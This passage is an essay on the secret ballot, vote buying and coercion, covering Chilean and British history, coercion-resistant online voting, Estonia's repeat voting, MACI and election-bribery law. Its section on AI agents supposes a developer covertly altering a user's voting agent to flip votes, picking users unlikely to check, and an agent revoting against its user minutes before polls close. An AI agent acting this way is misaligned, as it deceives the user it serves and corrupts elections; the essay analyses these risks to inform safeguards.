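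$$p_{\text{independent}}=b+v,\qquad p_{\text{worker}}=b$$

The independent farmer wants to be paid for voting against his own side. The worker also dislikes voting against his side, but the party pays his landlord instead, who can make him comply by threatening to withdraw the rent. A party can therefore buy votes more cheaply from landlords than from voters, and can get many votes by dealing with one person. This would help explain why, in the histories that Baland and Robinson draw on, employers usually supplied votes to parties in bulk and individual voters seldom sold their own.

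### What the Australian ballot changed

In 1856 Victoria, then a British colony in Australia, passed a law that gave voters a standard official ballot. The other Australian colonies followed within ten years. Britain's Ballot Act became law on 18 July 1872, and the government promised it would secure "the independence of the voter", according to History Today's *On the Ballot* (2022). Massachusetts became the first American state to adopt the system statewide in 1888, and South Carolina became the last in 1950.

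The Australian ballot combines several rules, each of which blocks a different way for the patron to observe the vote. The state prints all the ballots alike, so a watcher can't tell them apart by colour or thickness. Each ballot lists every candidate, so nobody has to ask for a particular party's paper. Officials hand out the ballots only at the polling place, which makes it much harder for a patron to give someone a completed ballot and watch him put it in the box. This also weakens the patron's demand, because he has to name a candidate and rely on the voter to mark the paper.

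The voter marks the paper alone behind a screen, so others cannot see the choice and the voter cannot show it to them. Teorell and colleagues explain that the political scientist Stein Rokkan treated these as two separate tests of secrecy. The first is whether voters can hide their choice from people they fear. The second is whether they are unable to prove it to people they want to convince, such as someone offering money. A curtain that voters may leave open meets only the first test, because they can still let a vote buyer watch.

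The ballots must then be mixed. If they lie in the box in the order they were cast, an official who remembers the queue can match each ballot to its voter. Germany introduced envelopes and better voting booths in 1903 and standard ballot boxes in 1913.

Patrons could still carry out their threats under these rules. After the Ballot Act, a landlord could evict a tenant as easily as before, but he no longer knew which tenant had defied him. He could still punish a whole village for how it voted if he could find out its total. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, points out that a unanimous result reveals everyone's vote. In a large district, though, one tenant's vote barely changes the total, so a threat to punish everyone gives each tenant little reason to obey.

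Many countries adopted only some of the secret ballot's rules. In Britain, voters who could not read told the clerk their choice aloud, often in front of party agents, and a court examining a disputed election could match a ballot to its voter. Costa Rica introduced paper ballots in 1925 but let the parties supply them, which a newspaper called "a caricature of the secret ballot". Swedish parties may still hand out their own ballot papers outside polling stations, and voters can pick one up inside in full view. Teorell and colleagues therefore chose not to list the years in which countries introduced the secret ballot.

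### Did it free the voters?

The most direct evidence comes from Chile. If landlords had controlled the inquilinos' votes, right-wing parties should have done unusually well in places with many inquilinos and lost that advantage once the vote was secret. Baland and Robinson tested this using the 1957 and 1965 parliamentary elections in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, excluding those whose boundaries they could not reliably match to census data.

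In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 percentage points higher where the ratio of inquilinos to voters was one standard deviation higher. By 1965 the difference had disappeared. The right's share fell everywhere over those years, but by about 30 points in municipalities with more inquilinos than the median and by 16 in the others. In the province of Colchagua it dropped from 70.2% to 22.5%.

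The researchers did not know how many inquilinos were registered to vote, so they repeated the analysis under six different assumptions. The direction of the result stayed the same, but some estimates lost statistical significance, especially when the analysis allowed each province its own trend. In 1961, the first parliamentary election after the reform, the drop was smaller and often not significant. Voters may have needed time to trust the new ballot. The Christian Democrats, who grew quickly in the 1960s and appealed to rural voters, might also have won over many inquilinos even without the reform.

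The fall in land prices is harder to explain in that way. Baland and Robinson later collected land prices from around 31 May 1958, the date of the reform. According to the abstract reproduced in *Land and Politics*, the secret ballot lowered prices by about 26% in areas where this kind of tenancy predominated, presumably because buyers had been paying for the workers' votes as well as the land.

The political scientist Christopher Kam used British election petitions from 1820 to 1906 to study what candidates paid for votes. Teorell and colleagues report that, across about 500 elections, the secret ballot halved the price of a bribe. We would expect such a drop if candidates could no longer check whether voters had kept their promises. But the price did not fall to zero, so some candidates evidently still thought a bribe made a voter more likely to support them.

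If parties had been paying people to vote, turnout should have fallen when the payments stopped. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, attributed a 7 percentage point fall in turnout in the United States to the secret ballot. Using elections for governor in 48 states from 1870 to 1950, Aidt and Jensen estimated a fall of about 5.6 points. They found no statistically clear drop in 65 British constituencies between the elections of 1868 and 1874.

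Lower turnout is weak evidence that bribery had ended, because the new ballots were also harder to use. *Reevaluating the Vote Market Hypothesis* found a significant decline in turnout in American states whose ballots grouped candidates by office, and concludes that design mattered more than secrecy. A voter who could not read could drop a party's coloured ticket in the box, but might struggle with a long list of names. When Brazil adopted the Australian ballot in 1955, invalid votes rose, probably for this reason. Some of the fall in turnout may therefore reflect people whom the reform effectively disenfranchised. Where patrons had relied on threats, secrecy could instead raise turnout, as happened in Germany.

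Comparisons before and after a reform also have a timing problem, because patrons were already losing some of their control when the ballot became secret. Aidt and Jensen studied when 14 countries adopted the secret ballot between 1820 and 1913 and found that it tended to come as they grew richer. For a country that was average in other respects, a rise of one standard deviation in income per person increased the chance of reform in a given year from 0.3% to 2.6%. They argue that richer voters demanded larger bribes, so politicians had less reason to defend open voting. Mares likewise found that in Prussia the demand for reform came from politicians whose districts had varied economies, where intimidating voters was harder. The Chilean study is less affected by this problem because it compares places that came under the same law on the same day.

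### Voters who think someone can see

A secret ballot protects only the voters who believe it is secret. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (Dowling, Doherty et al., 2019) reports a December 2010 survey of 2,876 Americans. About 12% said that their choices were not kept secret. When asked how hard it would be for politicians, union officials or employers to find out how they had voted, 36% said it would be "not too difficult" or "not difficult at all". People who had never voted were especially doubtful about secrecy. In the inequality above, people who doubt that their ballots are secret overestimate $q_d$.

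Experiments suggest that doubts about ballot secrecy keep some people from voting. *The effect on turnout of campaign mobilization messages addressing ballot secrecy concerns* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2017) summarises two large ones, both with people who were registered but had never voted. In Connecticut in 2010, a letter from the state explaining how it protects secrecy raised turnout by 3.8 percentage points compared with another official letter about the election. In six states in 2014, a similar letter from a private group raised turnout by about 1 point compared with no letter.

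The researchers' own experiment in Mississippi found no effect, but only 1.4% of the people who got no letter voted, and the state had no competitive statewide or congressional race that year. None of these studies shows that doubters change their vote to please an employer. But American employers try to influence workers' votes "surprisingly" often, according to YouGov's *Does A Secret Ballot Protect Individuals From Political Advocacy In The Workplace?* (2012). A worker who thinks the boss can find out how they voted might well comply.

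### The case for voting in the open

John Stuart Mill, a leading liberal of his day, opposed the secret ballot in 1861. He argued that because voters have power over other people, each has a duty to consider the public interest as if the election depended on him alone. He thought voting, like any other public duty, should take place "under the eye and criticism of the public". Legislators' votes are usually public for much the same reason.

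Mill knew that landlords had used open voting to control votes, but he thought their hold had weakened over the previous thirty years and that the voter's own selfishness was now the greater danger. Aidt and Jensen's findings suggest he was right that their hold was weakening. Kam's figures suggest he overestimated how much, since the secret ballot could hardly have halved the price of bribes if vote buying had already died out.

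The philosophers Geoffrey Brennan and Philip Pettit revived the case for open voting in 1990. Critics like them complain that secrecy "privatizes politics", as Teorell and colleagues put it. Voters who may have to explain their votes to neighbours have a reason to look for grounds the neighbours could accept. Secrecy removes that reason and lets people vote out of spite or greed without having to justify it. This argument is strongest where no one person has much power over the voter.

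Double Aspect's *Keeping Secrets* (2015) replies to a more recent proposal for open voting. It cites research finding that people already vote mostly for what they take to be the national interest, even in secret, so making votes public would have less selfish voting to correct. The essay also argues that the police probably couldn't deal with the intimidation open voting would bring, because pressure can be subtle and victims are often reluctant to complain. Online shaming would add to the intimidation.

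Mill wanted the whole public to judge each vote so that voters would consider the public interest. But the people with the strongest reason to look up a vote are those who can reward or punish the voter for it, such as a landlord or employer. A tenant who votes as his landlord wants in order to keep his farm considers the public interest even less than one who votes selfishly in private. Open voting could serve Mill's purpose among people who are roughly equal and independent, but nineteenth-century tenants depended on their landlords.

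### How patrons adapted

The secret ballot hid how people voted but not whether they voted, so patrons began to pay for turnout. Kam found that after the reform, British candidates spent a larger share of their money on getting likely supporters to the polls and on "treating" (giving voters food and drink). Candidates who knew which streets favoured them could do this without seeing how anyone voted.

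Patrons could also pay the other side's supporters to stay at home. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser looked for this in New York newspapers from before and after the state's 1890 reform. Aidt and Jensen cite examples from their study. An abstention is easier to check than a vote, since the patron's agent only has to see who turns up. But it takes twice as many abstentions as switched votes to change the margin by the same amount.

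Some parties turned to cheating that did not involve the voter. Didi Kuo and Jan Teorell studied 465 petitions about elections to the US House of Representatives between 1860 and 1940. After states adopted the Australian ballot, accusations of bribery and intimidation fell, while accusations of padding the electoral roll and stuffing ballot boxes rose.

Vote-buying also continues where secrecy is incomplete. In Argentina, where parties still printed their own ballots, 37% of voters in a 2003 survey said party workers could find out how someone had voted. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Vote Buying* (2023) notes that the practice remains a problem in many democracies with a secret ballot, especially in poorer countries.

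Postal voters don't have to mark their ballots alone. In a survey by Dowling and colleagues, 19% of people who had ever voted had last done so by post or absentee ballot, and many postal voters filled in the ballot with others present. Most of these cases were probably harmless. But a relative or employer can watch the voter fill in the ballot, and a voter who wants to sell their vote can let the buyer see the ballot and post it.

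Phones let voters prove how they voted again, because a voter can photograph the marked ballot in the booth and send the picture to a buyer. The picture is imperfect evidence, since in many places the voter can then say that the ballot was spoiled and ask for another. Some American election offices also release scanned images of ballots, so a voter could write an agreed mark on the ballot for a buyer to look for. This is one reason the law often bans such marks. Officials try to black them out before release, but *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (2023) warns that they may miss some.

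The secret ballot also protects only the vote. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still control any political activity he can observe, such as joining a union or a demonstration, by threatening to fire workers. After 1958, a Chilean landlord could still see which of his workers went to a meeting, even though he could no longer tell how they voted.

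## What ballot secrecy can and cannot do when an AI agent casts the vote

Chilean landlords lost control of their workers' votes after 1958 because they could no longer see how the workers voted. Secrecy would have made no difference if the landlords had filled in the ballots themselves, and the developer of an agent that votes for Ruth is in roughly that position. It does not need her to obey, so it does not need to check whether she did. Ballot secrecy therefore does not stop the developer from steering her vote, and it makes the steering harder for others to notice.

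### Control without observation

A threatened voter has a reason to obey when $(q_d-q_o)L>v$, and secrecy protects him by making $q_d$ and $q_o$, the two chances of punishment, equal. None of these terms matters to a developer. Ruth faces no punishment, nobody offers her money, and she may believe she has voted as she wished. Her vote depends on whether the agent follows her views, and hiding the ballot does not change that.

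Nineteenth-century vote buyers wanted proof that a voter had kept the bargain. A developer can get better evidence before the election by running an agent it has altered on a few thousand invented voters and counting how many votes change. It can then adjust the agent until it gets the number it wants.

Secrecy also makes it less likely that anyone will discover a developer's interference. Suppose the developer flips 10,000 votes. If votes were public, users could look theirs up, and a journalist could ask a few hundred of them whether the votes matched their views. With secret ballots, outsiders see only totals, and a small shift in a close race looks like a change in public opinion. Legislators vote in public partly so that constituents can catch them voting against their constituents' wishes. Ruth's agent represents her much as a legislator does, but publishing its votes would reveal hers.

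*Recommendations to OSCE ODIHR* explains, in a discussion of internet voting, that vote secrecy exists to keep would-be coercers from finding out what a voter really wants. An AI agent needs to know what a voter really wants to represent her. If the agent runs on a company's servers, the company may learn this too, and the voter then relies on the company to keep the information from people who could use it against her.

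### The agent's log as a receipt

Suppose Ruth's employer wants a ballot measure on overtime pay to fail. If she votes in a booth, she can lie when he asks how she voted. If an agent votes for her, he can tell her to open it in front of him. Its memory holds what she said about overtime, and its log would normally show her instructions, the vote and the time. The employer can then punish her only if she disobeyed, so a threat from him works as well as a landlord's threat to his tenants did under open voting. Ruth could also show the log to someone who had offered to pay for her vote.

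How much the log proves depends on how much she has delegated. If the agent only gave advice, she can say she ignored it. If it cast the vote, the log is a record of the vote. She might delete the entry, but the employer could treat a missing entry as disobedience. Before the election, he could also watch her tell the agent to vote his way, then check later that the instruction is still there.

A log can help a coercer even if it doesn't record whom the voter chose, as Estonia's internet voting shows. Estonians can vote online several times, and only the last vote counts, so someone who voted under pressure can vote again in private. Voters sign each vote with a national electronic ID. Treier (2026), in *Testing for Trust*, points out that the ID service keeps a history of these signatures that the voter can open. A coercer can demand to see this history after the election, and the number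 and times of the signatures can show that the voter voted again after the coercer left.

Treier compared six remedies, including dummy entries and a separate credential for voting. A filter that keeps voting entries out of the history was the only one to rate highly on effectiveness, ease of introduction and fit with regulation. An operator could similarly build an agent that keeps no readable record of its votes, but then Ruth could not review them either.

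### Votes inferred from personal data

An outsider may be able to guess Ruth's vote without the log. Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022) argue in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot* that such guessing has made the secret ballot much less effective at protecting people from punishment for their votes. They imagine a landlord who runs an apartment building for Catholics. After a referendum on banning same-sex marriage, he hires a data company to find out how his tenants voted. Public lists in the United States show who voted, and the company adds social media posts and data bought from other firms. It estimates a 92% chance that a tenant called Mary voted against the ban. The landlord tells her neighbours, who shun her until she moves out. In a second version, he keeps the finding to himself and evicts her on a pretext, so a law against evicting people for their votes would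 not help her.

The accuracy figures that Mainz and colleagues cite vary widely. In one study, Facebook likes alone predicted voting intentions in a multi-party system with 60–70% accuracy, and a model for the 2016 US presidential election reached 82.5%. A tool from *The Economist* and YouGov gave a 97% chance of a Democratic vote for one very specific profile. A figure of 92% is therefore believable for some voters but not for all.

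Mainz and colleagues leave vote-buying out of their argument, because a prediction cannot show that a particular person kept a bargain. They suggest that fear of punishment could influence how people vote next time, but this seems doubtful if the landlord has only a prediction. The company's estimate depends on things like Mary's car and posts, so it would have been 92% even if she had voted for the ban. This makes $q_d$ and $q_o$ equal again in the inequality, so she has a reason to change what she posts but not how she votes. Inference from personal data lets a landlord punish people for their opinions, but an agent's log would also let him control their votes, because what it shows depends on how they voted.

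An agent's profile of Ruth is also likely to be more accurate than a guess from Facebook likes, since she wants it to be right. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* warns that the political information that digital twins need could be used to monitor, influence or control citizens, particularly if a democracy becomes more authoritarian. A government that obtained the profiles could identify its opponents without seeing any ballots.

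Stored profiles and usage records could also help a provider steer votes by showing whose votes are safest to flip. RIA's *I-voting* (2025), from Estonia's information system authority, reports that nearly 10% of online voters used an app to check their votes in the 2024 European election. If a tenth of an agent's users checked, and the provider flipped 10,000 votes at random, about 1,000 people would find a wrong vote. If it chose only people who never check and have never mentioned the issue, hardly anyone would. Keeping this information from the provider would make steering riskier but would not prevent it, because the provider could still flip votes without knowing anything about the voters.

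*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* proposes, as one remedy, giving citizens control over the model, code and data behind their twins and collecting as little data as possible. In that work, limited demographic information was enough to usefully predict a group's preferences. But for a single voter like Ruth, the less the agent knows about her, the more often it has to guess, and its guesses depend heavily on the model. The thesis also suggests building twins of elected representatives from public records instead, which would avoid private profiles but leave Ruth without a delegate of her own.

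### Receipt-freeness and fake credentials

Designers of internet voting have worked on the problem of receipts for decades. In a simple system, Ruth encrypts her vote, signs it and posts it on a public board. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can link them to names, then decrypt and count them. Ruth can confirm that her vote arrived by finding its encrypted form on the board. But a vote buyer can give her a vote he has already encrypted, then check the board to see whether she posted it.

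In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) identified this as a defect of all earlier systems that let voters verify their votes. A voting booth gives people "plausible deniability", and these systems took it away. They set out to design a receipt-free system, in which voters could not prove how they had voted even if they wanted to. In *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) note that later work found the design was not receipt-free.

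Juels and colleagues also showed that receipt-freeness does not prevent all coercion. A coercer can order people not to vote and then check who did. He can make them submit a random choice, which cancels much of a party's advantage in a district where it is strong. Or he can demand a voter's secret key and vote in her place. A voting system has the stronger property of coercion resistance if voters can appear to obey such orders and still vote freely.

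Their solution gives each voter a credential, a secret number that she receives at registration. The election authorities publish the list of voters with their encrypted credentials. To vote, Ruth posts her encrypted choice and encrypted credential on the board without her name. If a coercer demands her credential, she gives him a false one she has made up. Votes cast with it appear on the board like any others, and she votes with the real one when she is alone. After the election, the authorities shuffle the votes and the list, then compare the encrypted credentials without revealing them. They discard votes whose credentials match nothing on the list, and the coercer cannot tell whether his was among them.

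This works only if registration is free of interference, voters can post anonymously, and most of the authorities are honest. The work of counting also grows with the square of the number of voters, though later designs have reduced this work. Voters still face the difficulty of hiding the real credential and lying convincingly about the false one. *E-Vote Your Conscience* (2024) raises the concern that people may mix the two up or be unable to create a false one under pressure.

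The scheme protects Ruth from a coercer who lacks her real credential. But an agent needs that credential to vote for her, so she would also be giving it to whoever controls the agent. The authorities would accept the agent's votes as hers. *E-Vote Your Conscience* discusses a similar danger at registration, where a dishonest official could keep the real credentials and give voters only fakes. If Ruth gave her agent both real and fake credentials, it could cast the vote she asked for with a fake and a different vote with the real one. She would have trouble finding out, because the scheme is designed to make counted and discarded votes look the same.

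### Voting again

Estonia relies on repeat voting instead. According to *Stages of i-voting in voter application* on Valimised.ee, the country's official election site, people can vote online until 8 p.m. on the Saturday of election week. Since 2021, they have also been able to replace an online vote with a paper one until the evening of election day. A woman whose husband watches her vote on Tuesday can vote again on Wednesday, with no secret number to hide. But she may have to do this at every election. *TRIP* (2022) argues that a coercer who believes he has the real credential is less likely to come back with new demands.

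Online voting is common in Estonia, where voters cast 270,818 of the 594,117 votes online in the October 2025 local elections (Valimised.ee, 2025). Few people override their online vote with a paper ballot. Almost 2,000 of the almost 274,000 online voters did so in the 2021 local elections, and 23,600 voted more than once, according to ERR News' *Almost 2,000 people 'canceled' e-vote with paper ballot*. In the 2023 parliamentary election, a little over 1,300 people used the paper override, according to ERR News' *OSCE recommends Estonia boost public confidence in e-voting*. These figures do not show how many people were escaping pressure and how many had changed their minds.

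The *Opinion on the Regulation of Internet Voting* (2025) from ODIHR, the election-monitoring office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes repeat voting as Estonia's response to the risks of voting outside a polling station. It also recommends watching for abuse in care homes and wherever several people vote on a device that someone else has provided. An agent that one operator supplies to thousands of voters would raise a similar concern on a much larger scale.

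Repeat voting fails if the coercer stays until voting closes. Loki, a system proposed in 2024, was meant to solve this without a secret credential. The voter attaches to each vote a list showing which of her earlier votes she cast freely. If she gives the coercer a false list, a trusted server ignores his vote. But *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion* (Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias, 2026) shows that voting patterns are predictable enough for a coercer to guess the right list. The paper also proves that in a large class of systems, including all the well-known designs, no defence can work at every moment unless the voter and the authorities have agreed on a secret beforehand. Roughly, this is because a coercer who has everything the voter has can do anything she can do.

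An agent can also replace a vote that has already been cast. Suppose Ruth votes in a system like Estonia's and has given her agent the codes for signing votes. On Monday it votes as she asked, and she checks the result. At 7:59 on Saturday evening, a minute before online voting closes, it votes again, the other way. In the election system's records, this looks the same as Ruth changing her mind. She can still replace the vote with a paper one at a polling station on Sunday, which the agent cannot do, but she has no reason to go unless she knows what happened.

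### MACI and its coordinator

Some online organisations vote on a blockchain, a shared ledger that anyone can read, so receipts are hard to avoid. *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* proposes a method, known as MACI, to make those receipts worthless. *Minimum Anti-Collusion Infrastructure*, by WhiteHat, Tan and colleagues, credits the idea to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain.

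Each voter registers a key for signing messages. She encrypts every message so that only a coordinator can read it, then posts it publicly. A message can either cast a vote or replace her key. If a buyer pays Ruth, she can show him a vote signed with her key, but she can't prove that the vote counts, because she may have already replaced that key. At the end, the coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms mathematically that the count followed the rules without revealing any vote.

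A reader of the proposal soon noticed that whoever posts the first message can prove that no key change came before it, and so can sell that vote. One suggested fix was software that changes everyone's key as soon as voting opens.

The coordinator cannot forge or drop votes but can read all of them. According to PSE, which publishes MACI's documentation, voters can prove how they voted only to the coordinator. A corrupt coordinator could therefore tell a vote buyer which voters had kept the bargain. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes letting voters retire a key and prove that they are entitled to a new one without revealing which key they retired. The coordinator would then not know who cast each vote, but protection against vote-buying would still depend on the coordinator's honesty.

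Giving an agent a MACI key would be risky. Under the original proposal, voters are meant to control their own keys and must put down a deposit that anyone else with the key can take. An agent with Ruth's key could also replace the key and lock her out. The proposal gives two people who share a key an even chance of changing it first, but a software agent would probably change it before Ruth could.

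### Selling the key

Receipt-freeness stops a vote seller from proving how she voted, but a buyer who controls her key does not need proof, because he casts the vote himself. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) uses this to argue that vote-buying is very hard to prevent on a blockchain.

Selling a key is normally dangerous for both sides, because the same key may control the seller's money and the buyer cannot be sure that the seller has not kept a copy. Trusted hardware could remove both dangers. The chip runs a program that its owner cannot tamper with, and it can prove to others which program it is running (attestation). The seller could still spend her money, but the program would let her vote only as the buyer wanted and would guarantee that she was paid. A "Dark DAO" is an organisation that buys votes in this way while hiding how many people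 have joined, possibly even from its own organisers.

Checking voters' identities would not help, because the sellers are real people who are entitled to vote. The argument applies wherever users create their own keys outside a trusted setting, since a key could have been inside such a device from the start. The MACI proposal lists this as a problem it does not solve. In 2018 the practical obstacles included the need for a licence from the chipmaker Intel and security flaws in the chips, but Hacking Distributed predicted that the hardware would improve.

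Like the seller's program, an agent with Ruth's key can vote by somebody else's rule while handling the rest of her affairs normally. Hacking Distributed suggested that voting in a set way might become standard behaviour for many digital wallets. People who join a Dark DAO at least know that they have sold their votes, and they get paid.

### Checking the agent without creating a receipt

Ruth needs to know how her agent voted, but evidence that convinces her would usually convince her employer too. When she votes in a booth, she knows how she voted because she marked the paper, and she cannot show anyone else that memory. With an agent she has to rely on a report, and the more convincing it is, the better it works as proof for her employer. To be safe, the evidence has to depend on something only she knows, such as which of her voting credentials is real or whether she voted again later.

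One compromise is a receipt that hides the vote. *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016) describes how the cryptographer David Chaum reintroduced receipts in 2004 with their contents masked. A voter can use one to check that her ballot reached the count unchanged, but a vote buyer learns nothing from it. This guards against dishonest officials, but it does not help if the agent chose the wrong candidate before encrypting the vote, because the masked receipt would look just as valid.

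Another option, used in Estonia, is to let voters check their vote privately and then override it. A buyer learns little from seeing one online vote, since a later one may have replaced it. But the ID history can reveal the later vote. Treier's filter would hide that entry from the coercer, but also from Ruth, and it might be her only warning that her agent had voted again without permission. Treier accepts that any remedy must keep the history useful for detecting misuse.

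Ruth would be safer if the agent had a weaker credential than hers, so that her vote always replaced the agent's, even if the agent voted last. She would then hold a secret that the agent does not have, in line with the result of Qiao and colleagues. She would still have to notice the wrong vote, and a coercer could demand the stronger credential.

Even if she noticed, she might be unable to prove it. Suppose the 1,000 people who found a wrong vote in the earlier example complain. The company can answer that each of them gave a different instruction from the one they now claim, and a receipt-free system leaves them no evidence to show a court. A thousand complaints alleging errors against the same side would be hard to dismiss, but the losing side could also organise false complaints.

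Election officials could instead measure the problem without identifying anyone. *Survey on Remote Electronic Voting* (2017) describes "coercion evidence", a public test that gives an upper limit on the percentage of coerced votes. It can detect the use of leaked credentials even if the voters don't know about the leak, as long as they vote normally themselves. It might therefore expose an agent that voted on behalf of people who had also voted themselves, in person or online. Ruth's case is harder because she delegated her vote to avoid casting one herself, so there may be no second vote to compare. People could also distort the measure by voting dishonestly.

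*Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) accepts imperfect protection against coercion in return for a simple system with a reliable count, partly on the grounds that large-scale vote-buying is bound to become public, which gives the authorities time to respond. Steering by a developer might never become public, since no voter has to take part knowingly. That strengthens the case for letting users check how their agents voted, even if some users could then sell the proof. Public exposure would probably also help against an employer who demanded thousands of workers' logs, but not against a husband who demanded his wife's.

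In a public election, Ruth can avoid the conflict by using the agent only for advice and marking the ballot herself. She then knows how she voted, and her employer can see only the agent's recommendation in the log. But the developer can still steer her through that recommendation.

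## Vote-buying and intimidation law applied to AI agents

A secret ballot makes bribes and threats less likely to work. Other laws punish the bribe or threat itself, so prosecutors can use them without knowing how anyone voted. But most of these laws require a payment or a threat, and a developer can quietly change a user's agent without making either.

### What the statutes forbid

The main American ban on vote-buying, 52 U.S.C. § 10307(c), makes it a crime to pay, offer to pay or accept payment for registering or voting when a candidate for federal office is on the ballot. The buyer and the voter each risk up to five years in prison. According to the Department of Justice's manual on election crimes, the payment can be anything with monetary value, including liquor, food stamps or lottery chances. The payer must intend it to induce or reward voting, but need not intend to influence the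 federal race. Courts have applied the ban to payments meant to help candidates for sheriff and school board.

The U.S. Code's *Expenditures to influence voting* creates a second offence, which covers paying people to vote for or against a candidate. It also covers paying them not to vote, which section 10307(c) does not mention. A wilful violation carries up to two years in prison.

Section 594 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code bans intimidating, threatening or coercing people to interfere with their right to vote as they choose. Prosecutors must show that the offender meant to make voters act against their will through fear of losing something of value. Congress passed the law in 1939, after supervisors had used federal jobs and relief payments to extract political support. It would cover an employer who threatened to fire an employee unless her agent's log showed the vote the employer wanted,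 provided a federal candidate was on the ballot. It might also cover an operator that threatened to close users' accounts unless they let their agents back its candidate.

In Britain, *Part II The Election Campaign* of the Representation of the People Act 1983 makes it bribery to give someone any "valuable consideration" to induce them to vote or refrain from voting. A voter who takes it is also guilty, as is anyone who pays a third person to procure a voter's vote. This last offence could matter when the third person runs an AI agent.

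The *Elections Act 2022* restated the separate offence of undue influence as a list of acts done to make people vote a certain way or to impede their free choice. Most involve harm or threats, including violence, financial loss, damage to reputation and "undue spiritual pressure". The government's *Elections Bill 2021 Summary factsheet* says intimidation is listed explicitly because a court examining an election in Tower Hamlets, in London, had found that the old law did not punish thuggish conduct at polling stations. The only deception on the list concerns the administration of an election, such as telling voters the wrong polling day, so lying about a candidate's record apparently would not count.

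### Why people may not sell their votes

*Vote Buying* (2000), by the election-law scholar Richard Hasen, gives three arguments for banning the practice. Poor people are more likely than rich people to sell, so a market would shift power to the rich. Buyers could use the votes to enrich themselves, with everyone else losing more than the buyers gain. And if votes belong to the community, individual voters have no right to sell them. The Justice Department's manual adds that honest voters have a right not to have their votes diluted by bought ones.

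Sensible people might sell their votes for too little because a single vote is unlikely to decide the result. Suppose a ballot measure would cost each of a million voters $20 and bring one company $5 million. A voter who thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that her vote will decide the result expects to lose a fifth of a cent by selling it, so an offer of $1 looks generous. The company can buy a majority for about $500,000. The measure then passes, and everyone who sold is $19 worse off.

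Legislators often trade votes, a practice known as logrolling. One might support another's bridge in return for help with a school. Each has one vote on each bill, so a rich member has no more to trade than a poor one. The trades also show how strongly members feel about different bills, and because their votes are usually public, constituents can punish a bad bargain at the next election. Logrolling can still be wasteful, since two members may pass two bad projects at other people's expense. A legislator who sells a vote for cash commits bribery, because the cash benefits only the legislator.

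Ordinary voters are sometimes allowed to trade votes too. During the 2000 presidential election, websites matched supporters of Ralph Nader in close states with supporters of Al Gore elsewhere, who could then promise to vote for each other's candidate. In *Porter v. Bowen* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution's protection of free speech covered these exchanges, which involved no money. Because ballots were secret, the partners had to trust each other. Agents that cast votes could enforce such swaps automatically among thousands of users, and an operator that chose the partners could influence which side gained.

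### Elon Musk's payments to signers and voters

Recent litigation over Elon Musk's payments shows how hard it is to enforce these laws even when the payment is public. Before the 2024 presidential election, America PAC, Musk's political committee supporting Donald Trump, gave away $1 million a day to registered voters in certain states who signed a petition supporting free speech and the right to bear arms. Hasen argued that limiting the prize to registered voters made it an illegal payment for registering, since a lottery chance counts as payment. Another view is that Musk was paying for signatures, many of them from people who had registered long before.

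Philadelphia's district attorney, Larry Krasner, challenged the giveaway as an illegal lottery that broke consumer protection law. Musk's lawyers replied that the winners were not chosen by chance, so it was not a lottery. On 4 November, the day before the election, the judge refused to stop the giveaway, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported. He later wrote that entrants had paid nothing to take part and that Krasner had shown no evidence of misuse "beyond mere speculation", according to the newspaper.

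The lawyers' answer led to a different kind of case, because Musk had said that winners would be picked "randomly" but the committee had selected them as spokespeople. Jacqueline McAferty of Arizona sued, saying she would never have signed or handed over her personal details had she known this (Fortune, 2024). In August 2025 a federal judge let her fraud and breach of contract claims go ahead but dismissed her claim under Texas's deceptive trade practices law, according to Asianet Newsable.

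In June 2026 a magistrate judge recommended that the fraud claim continue. According to Reuters, the committee's director had testified that he was "surprised" by Musk's choice of words. Musk settled two such lawsuits in October. NewsRadio WFLA's *Elon Musk Settles Lawsuits Over Voter Giveaways* (2026) reports that the terms are undisclosed and that Musk denies wrongdoing.

In 2025 Elon Musk backed Brad Schimel, a conservative candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court who lost by 10 points. *Wisconsin Judge Dismisses Election Bribery Lawsuit Against Elon Musk* (van Wagtendonk, 2026) reports that Musk offered $100 to people who signed a petition against "activist judges" and gave two people at a rally cheques for $1 million each. He had first posted that only people who had already voted could attend the rally. Wisconsin's attorney general sued, saying that this broke the state's ban on offering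 "anything of value" in exchange for voting. Musk deleted and reworded the post, then handed out the cheques.

The Wisconsin Elections Commission referred two complaints to prosecutors in July 2026 (Charniak, 2026, *Wisconsin declines to charge Elon Musk over bribery complaint*). A special prosecutor declined to bring charges the next month because he thought no jury would call the payments election bribery (Bauer, 2026, *Elon Musk's Wisconsin election bribery case, charges won't be filed*). On 19 November a judge dismissed a civil suit by a campaign group and two voters, ruling that the harm they said the payments did to Wisconsin's democracy was "not a concrete enough injury" to let them sue.

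None of these outcomes establishes that the payments were legal. But the prosecutor in Wisconsin had a public offer and photographs of the cheques, and still doubted he could win. Anyone prosecuting a developer for steering votes would probably have much less evidence.

### Free agents, paid operators and votes for sale

Suppose an operator gives a free one-year subscription, which normally costs $240, to anyone who proves they voted. If a federal candidate is on the ballot, this is probably illegal no matter whom the person votes for, because the subscription is worth money and rewards voting. British law would probably also treat it as bribery.

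A free ballot helper that anyone can use seems similar to a free ride to the polls, which the manual says is lawful because it makes voting easier for people who have already decided to vote. The operator might instead offer a general assistant, which also books flights and writes emails, free to users who let it choose their votes. The help with voting might be lawful, but the rest of the service looks like a payment. If users had to accept the assistant's picks to keep the free subscription, the operator would be buying votes for particular candidates.

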